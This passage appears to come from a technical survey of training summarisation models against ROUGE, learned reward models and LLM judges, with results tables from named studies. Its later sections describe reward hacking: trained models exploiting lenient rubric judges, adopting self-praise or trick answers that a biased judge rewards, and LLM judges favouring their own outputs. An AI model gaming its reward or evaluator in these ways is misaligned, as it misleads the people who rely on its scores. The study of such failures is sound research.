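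Suppose the random summary scores 0.45 and the other 0.40. The bracket is then −0.05, and training reduces the loss by making the words of the random summary more probable. If the random summary had scored 0.35, training would have made them less probable. Training therefore favours a random summary only if it scores higher than the model's own best attempt. Each summary gets a single score, so the same weight applies to all its words, including those that matched nothing in the reference.

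Paulus and colleagues also trained a third model on a mixture of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{ML}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The lopsided weight compensates for the difference in size between the two losses, since $L_{\text{RL}}$ multiplies the log-probabilities by a small difference in ROUGE. Both ROUGE-trained models started from the likelihood-trained one, so the experiment compares the same system with and without ROUGE optimisation.

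The articles came from CNN/Daily Mail, a dataset of news stories that uses each story's published highlights as the reference summary. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article), without knowing which system had written it. ROUGE scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
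|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points and lowered readability by 2.6. Relevance also fell, which is more damaging for ROUGE because its count of shared words is supposed to track content, not style. In one example, about a Formula One race, the ROUGE-trained summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1 against 41.6 for the likelihood-trained one, yet it trailed off into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Short, truncated sentences at the end were the most common fault. Such fragments may well have raised the score, since a driver's name can match the reference even outside a complete sentence. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always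 ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

ROUGE-L also ranks the ROUGE-only model first of the three systems, whereas the readers rank it last, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.33 for either kind of rating. Without that model, ROUGE-L and the readers agree on the order of the other two. ROUGE-2, which was not the reward, places the mixed model above the ROUGE-only model by only 0.07 points, which is enough to raise tau to 0.33. Three systems are far too few to estimate a correlation, but they show how one over-optimised system can distort the ranking on a small leaderboard.

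The mixed model improved on every measure, so some of its gain in ROUGE seems to have been real. But the human ratings rose by only about 0.3, and Paulus and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. Neither rating covered factual accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the race described the driver Jenson Button as someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article does not support. Other researchers soon adopted this mixed training. *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* (2018) used it with a ROUGE-L reward, citing the poor fluency that reinforcement learning alone produced.

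### Replacing ROUGE with a reward learned from ratings

Self-critical training compares two summaries of the same article, and ROUGE is weak at this kind of comparison. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries. For each of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, the data contained the reference summary and the outputs of four systems, including the mixed model of Paulus and colleagues. Five crowd workers had rated each summary from −1 to 1. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L.

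Böhm and colleagues also checked whether ROUGE could pick out the good summaries. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the best two of the five for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good met this definition, and it identified 43% of all the good summaries. In the simple noise model of the previous section, if the correlation were 0.3, only 9% of a gain in ROUGE would be a gain in quality. Even allowing for noise in the ratings, ROUGE is a poor signal to train on.

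They then trained a replacement. BERT, a pretrained language model, turned the article and the summary into vectors, and a small neural network turned the vectors into a score $r$. For two summaries $y_i$ and $y_j$ of the same article, the network learned to predict which one the raters had preferred:

$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

The learned score can be computed without a reference summary. On summaries left out of its training, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.51, and 56% of the summaries it identified as good were rated good. The training and test summaries came from the same four systems and had the same kind of ratings, so the results might have been worse on unfamiliar summarisers.

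To see what difference the reward makes, Böhm and colleagues retrained the system that SummEval lists as Fast-abs-rl. It selects sentences from the article and then rewrites them. They kept the rewriting component and changed only the reward for the selector. Three people rated the results for 20 articles from 1 to 3:

| Reward for the selector | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Human rating | Articles on which it won |
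|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 15 |

The version that people liked less scored higher on ROUGE. The one other difference between the versions was that the one with the learned reward had to stop adding sentences once it reached 1.2 times the length of the reference. Böhm and colleagues chose that limit to match the usual length of the original system's summaries, but it could still have shortened some of the longest. Six of the ROUGE-trained summaries contained repetition, compared with two of the others, and the limit may partly explain that difference.

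A second comparison used systems that only copy sentences. Five people rated summaries of 30 articles, again from 1 to 3. A system with the learned reward averaged 2.52, a ROUGE-trained system called Refresh averaged 2.27, and the copying-only version of Fast-abs-rl averaged 1.66. Their published ROUGE-1 scores, 39.6, 40.0 and 41.5, are in the opposite order. The reward cannot account for all of the difference in ratings, because the three systems also differ in design and the first received a bonus for choosing the article's opening sentences.

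Both experiments are good evidence that ROUGE was the worse of two targets. Neither included the same summariser trained without a reward, so they don't show whether optimising for ROUGE made the summaries worse than plain imitation would have. The results of Paulus and colleagues are more informative on that question.

### Selecting from up to 2,048 candidates

These experiments each tried only one or two strengths of optimisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) varied the strength and asked people to judge the results. They used Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had written. They first collected human choices between pairs of summaries and trained reward models to predict them, much as Böhm and colleagues had done, but with about 65,000 comparisons.

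In the main test of ROUGE, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained by imitation, wrote the candidate summaries. Best-of-N selection then kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models, with N as large as 2,048. The largest N corresponds to a divergence of 6.6 from the original model, using the measure from the previous section. Best-of-N uses only the order in which a metric ranks the candidates, so ROUGE and the reward models can be compared without putting them on a common scale.

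Selecting by ROUGE did not consistently improve the summaries. Human preference for the selected summaries peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower rate than with any of the reward models. Past the peak, quality also seemed to fall much faster. Stiennon and colleagues plotted these preference rates but did not tabulate them, so the order of the curves is more useful than the exact position of any peak.

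The comparison favoured ROUGE in one way and the reward models in another. ROUGE requires a reference, so it could be used to pick the candidate closest to the summary written by the post's author, whereas the reward models had access only to the post. But a copy of the reference gets the highest possible ROUGE score, and better summaries than these references were possible. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the references about 65% of the time, even after adjusting for length. ROUGE's low peak may therefore be due to the quality of the references as well as to the way it counts words.

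Learned rewards also failed when optimised far enough. In a separate experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model and gradually relaxed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The summaries improved at first, but then human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. The most heavily optimised summaries were long and full of odd phrasing, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post. Gao and colleagues later measured this pattern using a model in place of the human judges.

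Stiennon and colleagues also compared ROUGE and other metrics with human judgement. They took pairs of summaries from a single model and counted how often each metric gave the higher score to the summary a labeler preferred. Random choice would match the labeler half the time.

| Who or what agrees with a labeler | Imitation-trained model | Model trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 71% | 60% |
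| Reward model | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |

On the outputs of the feedback-trained model, ROUGE predicted labelers' preferences no better than chance. That model was not trained on ROUGE, so optimisation against ROUGE cannot explain the drop. Labelers also agreed less with each other, which suggests that the pairs had become harder to tell apart. The reward model, the kind of metric that had shaped those outputs, lost about as many points as ROUGE did. Someone who looked only at the reward model might have attributed its whole decline to over-optimisation. People preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries to those of the imitation-trained models, even though they scored slightly lower on ROUGE, so ROUGE can miss an improvement as well as exaggerate one.

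### Learning to rank candidates by ROUGE

A gentler way of optimising for ROUGE produced better results. In *SimCLS*, Liu and Liu (2021) left the summariser unchanged and trained a second model to choose among its outputs. The summariser was BART, a widely used pretrained model, which wrote 16 candidates for each article. During training, the candidates were ranked by their ROUGE scores against the reference, and the second model learned to reproduce this ranking from the article and the candidates alone. It could then choose a summary for a new article that had no reference.

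Using a second model to choose among BART's candidate summaries raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail from 44.39 to 46.67. Choosing at random gives 43.98, and choosing by ROUGE score against the reference gives 54.36, so the second model achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over random choice. The method also limits the damage that optimising for ROUGE can do, because it only returns summaries that BART wrote after ordinary training. These are much less likely to end in a string of fragments. On XSum, a dataset with one-sentence references, the gain was only half a point.

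Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, then built the ranking into the summariser itself. Number the candidates for an article from best to worst by ROUGE, and let $f(S)$ be the log-probability that the summariser assigns to candidate $S$, adjusted for length. The ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_i\sum_{j>i}\max\big(0,\ f(S_j)-f(S_i)+\lambda(j-i)\big)$$

A pair of candidates adds nothing to the loss if the better one leads in probability by at least the margin $\lambda(j-i)$, which grows with the difference in rank. Otherwise, training raises the better one's probability relative to the other's. The full loss adds this term to the ordinary imitation loss, with a weight of 100 in the best version. BRIO raised ROUGE-1 from BART's 44.29 to 47.78, a record for the dataset at the time.

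Neither paper's main experiments included human ratings, and both offered gains on BERTScore as evidence that the improvement went beyond ROUGE. BRIO raised BERTScore from 27.38 to 32.11, and a version trained to rank candidates by BERTScore reached 32.59, so training on ROUGE delivered about 90% of the improvement from training on BERTScore itself. Liu and colleagues concluded that BRIO was not exploiting the weaknesses of one particular metric. But both metrics compare the output with the same reference, which weakens that inference. In the SimCLS experiments, choosing candidates by their ROUGE score against the reference raised BERTScore from 64.65 to 70.77 (on a different scale) without changing the model that wrote them. A gain on BERTScore can therefore rule out a trick that depends on exact wording, but not a fault that comes from imitating the reference too closely.

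A more persuasive example is the phrase "click here", an obvious defect that optimising for ROUGE removed. The phrase was left over from the web pages in 331 of the 11,490 test references. BART had learned to produce it and did so in 96 of its summaries, while BRIO produced it in none. Candidates containing the phrase probably tended to score badly on ROUGE, so the training made them less likely.

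### What people found in BRIO's summaries

Human evidence came from Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, which covered both systems. Yixin Liu was the first author of all three papers, so this was not an independent check, although crowd workers made the judgements. The researchers broke each reference into small facts, which they called atomic content units. Crowd workers then marked which of these facts appeared in each system's summary. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of facts in the reference and $\mathcal{A}_s$ the subset found in summary $s$, the score is

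$$f(s,\mathcal{A}) = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

People were looking for facts, whatever the wording, and because this question is so narrow, their agreement was high, at 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance. Over 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, BART's summaries contained 38.8% of the facts, SimCLS's 40.5% and those of BRIO, which was trained using ROUGE, 44.0%. BRIO's summaries were also slightly shorter than BART's, at 69.6 words against 71.0, so greater length does not explain the extra facts. With a penalty for exceeding the reference's length, BRIO had the highest score of all 12 systems.

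For 100 of the articles, the researchers also collected ratings from 1 to 5 in three other ways. Raters compared the summary with the reference, judged how well it covered the article, or said how much they liked it without seeing the article. They used some of the same methods to rate the references themselves and summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model that was not trained on this dataset.

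| Summary | Facts from the reference | Compared with the reference | Compared with the article | Without the article | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 36.7% | 2.93 | 3.52 | 3.58 | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 42.9% | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.51 | 66.4 |
| GPT-3 | 26.8% | 2.74 | 3.76 | 3.72 | 69.5 |
| Reference | – | – | 2.94 | 2.85 | 54.9 |

When people judge summaries against the article instead of the reference, BRIO loses its advantage, GPT-3 moves from last to first, and the references themselves do worst. A reader who takes the article as the standard could conclude that BRIO's gain of three and a half ROUGE points reflects only a closer resemblance to summaries that people did not much like.

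That conclusion is probably too strong. Across the 12 systems, the average ratings from people who had seen the article correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who had not, and at 0.88 with length. Raters who were asked to check coverage may therefore have rewarded long, pleasant text, and if so, their scores could easily miss a real improvement in content. The fact counts are more reliable, but they measure only coverage of the reference's content. BRIO's gain is therefore real for users who want summaries like the CNN/Daily Mail highlights, but unproven for other users.

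How well ROUGE appears to perform also depends on the choice of standard. Across these 12 systems, ROUGE-1 had a system-level tau of 0.84 with the ratings based on the reference and −0.21 with those based on the article.

It is uncertain how common ROUGE still is as a training target. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues called it the most widely used reward for summarisers trained by reinforcement learning. The line of work has continued at least as far as *BRIDO* (2025), a follow-up to BRIO. For the main evaluation score, researchers now also use LLM judges, which Yang and colleagues found in nearly half of the papers from 2025. This does not show how far ROUGE's use has fallen, because a paper can report both.

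### Sample sizes, references and length

The human comparisons in these experiments were small. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* estimated how likely such a study is to detect a real difference between two systems when people score summaries by counting facts. With the usual 50 to 100 articles, the chance reached the customary 80% only for systems more than 5 points apart in ROUGE-1 recall. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, it was about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500. These figures do not carry over exactly to ratings of readability or overall quality. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the 2.6-point fall in readability in Paulus and colleagues' experiment, though it could explain the mixed model's 0.3-point improvement. Böhm and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two rewards on 20 articles, but its size is uncertain.

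Apart from the Reddit experiments, all these human comparisons used CNN/Daily Mail, whose references have known faults. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated the references 5.54 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the article. Length accounts for most of that gap, since the opening sentences would score an estimated 5.68 if cut to the references' average length. The researchers also examined 20 cases in which a labeler had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because it was written for readers who had already seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. A summariser that learns to match such references will also learn some of their faults. Optimising for ROUGE might do less harm with better references, but these experiments don't show how much less.

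Length also complicates comparisons between systems. Böhm and colleagues cite earlier research in which ROUGE F1 rose with length for summaries of 50 to 110 tokens (words or pieces of words). In their own test of copying systems, the one with the highest ROUGE and the lowest human rating also wrote the longest summaries, averaging 94.5 tokens against 83.4 and 85.6 for the others. They had told their raters to value conciseness, so the extra length may have raised the system's ROUGE score and lowered its human rating. The raters in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, by contrast, seem to have preferred longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap in human preference between their feedback-trained and imitation-trained models with 6.7 billion parameters.

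## Experiments that optimised summaries for learned metrics and LLM judges

Many of ROUGE's problems as a training target come from the reference summary, which may be incomplete or wrong. Most factual consistency metrics and LLM judges compare the summary with the article instead. Optimising for them can bring large improvements that readers confirm, but systems have also learned to exploit lenient judges and incomplete scoring criteria.

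### Rewarding summaries that the article supports

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an entailment classifier as the reward. They worked mainly with XSum, where the reference is the opening sentence of a BBC news article and the summariser sees only the rest. Opening sentences often contain details that the article does not repeat, and earlier research found that the remaining text supports only about 20% of these sentences. A summariser that imitates them therefore learns to add unsupported details.

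The researchers started from a summariser $\pi_0$ trained by imitation and continued with reinforcement learning. For a summary $y$ of an article $x$, the trained summariser $\pi$ received the reward

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log p(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)\; -\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is high when the classifier is confident that the article supports the summary. The second penalises the summariser for moving away from its starting point, and its average is the KL divergence multiplied by $\alpha$. Without this penalty, the summariser could learn to write sentences that are certainly true but say very little. Roit and colleagues tried a weak penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) and a stronger one ($\alpha = 0.2$, with less randomness in the choice of words). For comparison, they trained a summariser by imitation on only the 60% of training examples that the classifier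 accepted.

Three people then rated each system's summaries of 100 test articles. For each summary, they answered yes or no to whether the article supported it, whether it captured the important content and whether it was concise. They were told to answer no for even a slight fault. The percentages of yes answers have a margin of error of about five points.

| Training | Classifier accepts | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Length | Readers: supported | Readers: important content | Readers: concise |
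|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 41.1 | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Imitation, filtered data | 74.5% | 43.0 | 43.8 | 20.7 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, strong penalty | 83.2% | 48.4 | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, weak penalty | 94.7% | 54.8 | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

With the weak penalty, the classifier's acceptance rate rose by 30.7 points and the share of summaries that readers found supported rose by 29.3. These figures suggest that little of the gain in score was spurious, even though the same classifier supplied the reward and the evaluation. Q², a held-out metric based on question answering, also rose. ROUGE fell, but readers found only 23.6% of the references supported, so moving away from them was probably an improvement. Filtering the data looks worse by the same comparison, since it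 raised the acceptance rate by 10.6 points but the share that readers found supported by only 4.0. These comparisons are rough, because the classifier scored the whole test set and the readers saw only 100 articles.

Training also made the classifier much less useful for finding the remaining errors. Before reinforcement learning, it rejected 36% of summaries while readers rejected 73%, so it could have caught at most half of the unsupported ones. Afterwards, it rejected 5% while readers rejected 43%, so it could have caught at most 12% of them. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had marked as unsupported. In 28, the fault was a small addition, such as a name, number or job title. One summary correctly called a man an ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so the reward did not discourage them.

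Part of the improvement came from including less detail. With the weak penalty, summaries became 18% shorter, and the share of their words that also occurred in the article rose from 69% to 75%. The usual copied stretch remained about one word long, so the summaries had not turned into long copied passages. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from the strong-penalty run that had changed between acceptance and rejection during training. In 27, the summariser had dropped a detail such as a time or place. In 13, it had made a detail less specific, for example by saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Leaving out an uncertain detail is a legitimate way to make a summary more accurate, and readers did not think the summaries had lost important content.

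A smaller summariser, with 220 million parameters instead of 11 billion but otherwise identical settings, took this strategy much further and raised its reward by writing summaries half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model more reliably assigns low probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the penalty more effective.

They also compared their method on Reddit posts with the model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human feedback. The classifier accepted 99.4% of their summaries and 94.6% of the other model's, but only their system had been trained with the classifier as its reward. Their summaries also scored higher on Q², by a smaller margin of 77.6 to 74.2, and no human raters assessed these summaries. This comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the XSum experiment that their method improves quality.

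### Searching for the highest-scoring summary

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that a reference-free metric, which scores a summary without a reference, is equivalent to a summariser. A summariser gives every possible summary of an article a score, usually a probability, and searches for one that scores highly. A reference-free metric $\mathcal{M}$ also gives every possible summary $y$ of an article $x$ a score, so the same kind of search turns it into a system:

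$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\ \mathcal{M}(x,y)$$

By definition, no other system can get a higher score from that metric.

An exact search would have to consider every possible text, so Deutsch and colleagues used approximations. For summarisation they chose QuestEval, a question-answering metric that draws its questions from both the article and the summary. Starting with an empty summary, they repeatedly added the article sentence that raised the QuestEval score most, up to a fixed number of sentences. This procedure required no training, and its extracts scored higher on QuestEval than every system in SummEval and REALSumm, but on REALSumm they were among the worst summaries by ROUGE-2.

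Deutsch and colleagues then used these extracts in place of human references and scored every system with QAEval, a metric that draws questions from a reference and checks whether a summary answers them. These scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with the systems' QuestEval scores, so QuestEval ranked systems much as a comparison with its own highest-scoring extracts would. They warn that a system could lose points because its summaries differ from these extracts, even if the summaries are better.

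The experiment did not include human ratings, so the evidence that the extracts were poor comes from ROUGE, which is itself flawed. Deutsch and colleagues also found that nearly all the systems outscored the human references on QuestEval, and they interpret this as a bias against human writing. But QuestEval may have been right on these datasets, because readers in the previous section's experiments rated the CNN/Daily Mail references below several kinds of machine-made summary.

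The argument establishes only that it is possible to search for the highest-scoring summary. Whether that summary is bad depends on the metric's errors. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, the summariser with the highest entailment scores was also rated best by readers. Deutsch and colleagues accept that some qualities, such as faithfulness to the article, can be judged without a reference. They advise using reference-free metrics to diagnose a system's behaviour but not to measure progress.

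### Training on an LLM's rankings

Some metrics are explicitly language models that could write the summary themselves. GPTScore rates a summary by the average log-probability that an LLM assigns to its tokens $s_1,\dots,s_l$, given the article $D$:

$$\text{GPTScore} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},D)$$

GPTScore gives the highest scores to summaries that the LLM would be likely to produce. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained BART, a much smaller model, on these scores. They used the ranking method that BRIO had applied to ROUGE, with eight candidate summaries per article. After training on about 100 articles, BART's average GPTScore was −0.32, compared with −0.42 for a version trained only by imitation and −0.27 for the LLM's own summaries. Its ROUGE-1 overlap with the LLM's summaries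 was lower than the imitation version's (56.2 against 59.5), so the higher score did not come from closer copying. No people rated this version.

In one human comparison, training BART on GPT-4's explicit rankings produced better summaries than training it to imitate GPT-4's summaries. The researchers first trained BART to imitate about 10,000 summaries by GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. They then trained one version to imitate GPT-4's summaries and another to rank candidate summaries as GPT-4 did. When the researchers compared the two versions on 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles, they preferred the one trained on rankings by 39 wins to 17, counting ties as wins for both. Its summaries were only about one word longer.

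The judges disagreed when Liu and colleagues compared the small summarisers with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated summaries from the BART trained on GPT-4's rankings above its own. Crowd workers preferred GPT-3.5's summaries by 61 to 39, and GPT-4 also rated them higher. GPT-4 rated another BART, trained on about 280,000 summaries by the open model Llama 2, above GPT-3.5. The researchers preferred GPT-3.5 by 28 wins to 25, a margin too small to show that GPT-4 was wrong. GPT-4 was not used to train that BART, so direct optimisation cannot explain GPT-4's rating.

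The human and machine judgements were very noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement, the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.04, although any two of them gave the same answer 55% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with the researchers' majority was 0.11, compared with 0.06 for the average crowd worker. GPT-4 changed its verdict about half the time when the two summaries swapped places, so the researchers averaged over both orders. Liu and colleagues conclude that LLMs are better sources of training data than the original references, but advise against relying on LLMs alone to compare systems of similar quality.

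### LLM judges that favour their own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to summarise 1,000 articles from each of XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people, without being told who had written them. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence that its own summary was better. GPT-3.5 preferred another system's summaries to its own, which is unusual for a judge.

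Two models' average confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 100%. Suppose GPT-4 is 70% confident in its own summary and GPT-3.5 is 60% confident in its own. If both applied the same standard, GPT-3.5 would be only 30% confident in its own summary, so at least one of them is favouring its own work. Showing this takes no human ratings, but they would be needed to tell which model is doing so and how much of each preference is justified.

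This circularity can arise without any training or selection. What a model has learned about good summaries affects both how it writes and how it judges, so it may miss the same faults in both tasks. In Pombal and colleagues' terms, the evaluation and the output share errors from the start. If a leaderboard uses GPT-4 as the judge and also ranks GPT-4, the model may gain an advantage even if its developers never optimised for that leaderboard.

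Panickssery and colleagues propose that models favour their own summaries because they recognise them. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those by other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to do this with 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries grew with it. The most direct evidence of a cause is that, when the researchers labelled each XSum summary with the other's author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the one carrying their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/Daily Mail or for Llama 2, so recognition is probably only part of the explanation. The order of the summaries also added serious noise, since reversing it changed the choice in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2.

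This bias could grow when the judge also supplies the reward, because training would then move the summariser towards text like the judge's own.

### LLM judges in current summarisers

Recent summarisation projects that use LLM judges often report a problem with length. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model at LinkedIn to summarise members' profiles and job searches. A larger LLM read each summary and predicted which jobs the member would apply for, and the reward depended on how well the predictions matched the member's behaviour. Without a limit on length, the summaries grew so quickly that the researchers stopped the run early. Asking for brevity in the prompt slowed the growth, but only an explicit penalty stabilised the length, at about 150 tokens. The researchers evaluated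 the summaries with an LLM judge and by how useful they were for ranking jobs. The ranking test is more independent, but it does not measure what a human reader would think of the summaries.

*SUMONE* (2026) includes a length penalty from the beginning. Its summariser condenses an AI agent's history, and a model then tries to reconstruct hidden blocks of that history from the summary. For each block $i$ in the hidden set $\Omega$, an LLM judge scores precision $p_i$ (how much of the reconstruction is correct) and recall $r_i$ (how much of the original it recovers). The reward for a summary $S$ is

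$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}(p_i+r_i)\; -\; \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length and $\lambda$ sets the price of each extra word. Without the second term, a summary that preserved nearly the whole history could score best. The penalty prevents that particular exploit, but the choice of $\lambda$ then decides how much information is worth a given amount of text.

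Other faults are harder to measure than length. In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a summariser learned to match a larger teacher model, which gave high scores to some of the summariser's repetitive or invented text. Further training on GPT-4.1's preferences reduced these faults, but this training also relied on a model's judgement. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewarded summaries for staying on topic. Two of its authors read 200 of the summaries and found no excessive repetition of topic words. That rules out one obvious way of exploiting the reward, but they were looking for a pattern they already expected and may have missed others.

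The revision loop of Nguyen and colleagues provides better human evidence. Three graduate students compared first drafts with revised summaries for about 90 documents, without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version overall in 89% of cases, for coverage in 97%, for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in only 46%. The loop was therefore very good at adding missing content but made little difference to clarity, even though its judge also scored clarity.

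The improvement in scores depends heavily on which summaries are counted. Across all summaries, average ratings rose by 0.5% at most, since most first drafts already scored above 4 out of 5. The paper's headline gains of 33% in accuracy and 39% in coverage come from summaries that initially scored below 4. A group selected for low scores will include some summaries that were scored too harshly, and their scores would tend to rise on a second rating even without revision. The judge's scores also decide when the loop stops, so only the students' blind comparisons are independent evidence.

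### Rubrics and judges outside summarisation

The most detailed recent studies of how systems exploit judges concern other tasks. Many use a rubric, a list of criteria that an LLM checks one by one. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge considers criterion $k$ satisfied and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Training a model against a rubric can go wrong because the judge applies the criteria badly or because the criteria leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes in experiments on medical and scientific questions. The researchers trained one model against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading LLMs from different companies, none of them used in training, then checked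 the answers against the same rubrics.

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the judge the whole panel rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge typically gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or discussed the right topic without making the required claim. An LLM that checks a summary for a list of facts could easily make the same mistakes.

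A better judge did not compensate for an incomplete rubric. On medical questions, the panel of three LLMs preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge for 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers for 78% when it judged without them. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things that an answer should contain, so adding material was the easiest way to gain points. No people compared the two sets of answers, although the panel had agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with each other. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that quality under rubric rewards first rises and then falls on tasks unlike those used in training, as Gao and colleagues found for reward models. It proposes scoring a random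 subset of the criteria each time, which doesn't require extra models as an ensemble of reward models does.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased an LLM judge by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the trained model learned to include the feature, while the judge's score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a test of health advice, training without the bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The rewarded features resemble the stock phrase in the theory section's noise model, and the next section describes fixed phrases that raise factual consistency scores.

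A second LLM judge did not always detect the damage. After training on instructions with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by an LLM, it scored higher with the bonus (10.5) than without it (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores for some of the same habits that the training had encouraged.

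Not every fault in a judge gets exploited. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with LLM judges that sometimes accepted an answer consisting only of "{" or "Thought process:". A hidden program checked the answers against the correct results, so these experiments did not need a second LLM to measure true quality. The researchers predicted that training would first exploit the trick with the highest exposure:

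$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the model tries the trick} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

In their main experiments, training led to exploitation in 12 of 36 runs, and in all 12 the first trick to spread was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate were right in just six of the 12. However, the researchers had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training for exploitation to occur. The original model had produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward.

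If summarisers behave in the same way, an audit of a metric should include summaries the system already tends to write, as well as the worst text the metric accepts. This behaviour may also help explain why Roit and colleagues' large summariser improved under an imperfect classifier. It began with fluent summaries, many of which already earned a good reward, and the penalty discouraged it from moving far from them. A summariser that starts weaker, or trains for longer without such a penalty, would be more likely to learn to produce text that the classifier wrongly rewards.

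## Bad summaries built to score well

Some researchers test a metric by deliberately writing bad summaries for it to score. If text that no reader would accept gets a high score, the metric has a loophole that an optimised summariser might exploit. This test does not need human ratings when the summaries are obviously bad.

### Broken sentences that outscore good summarisers

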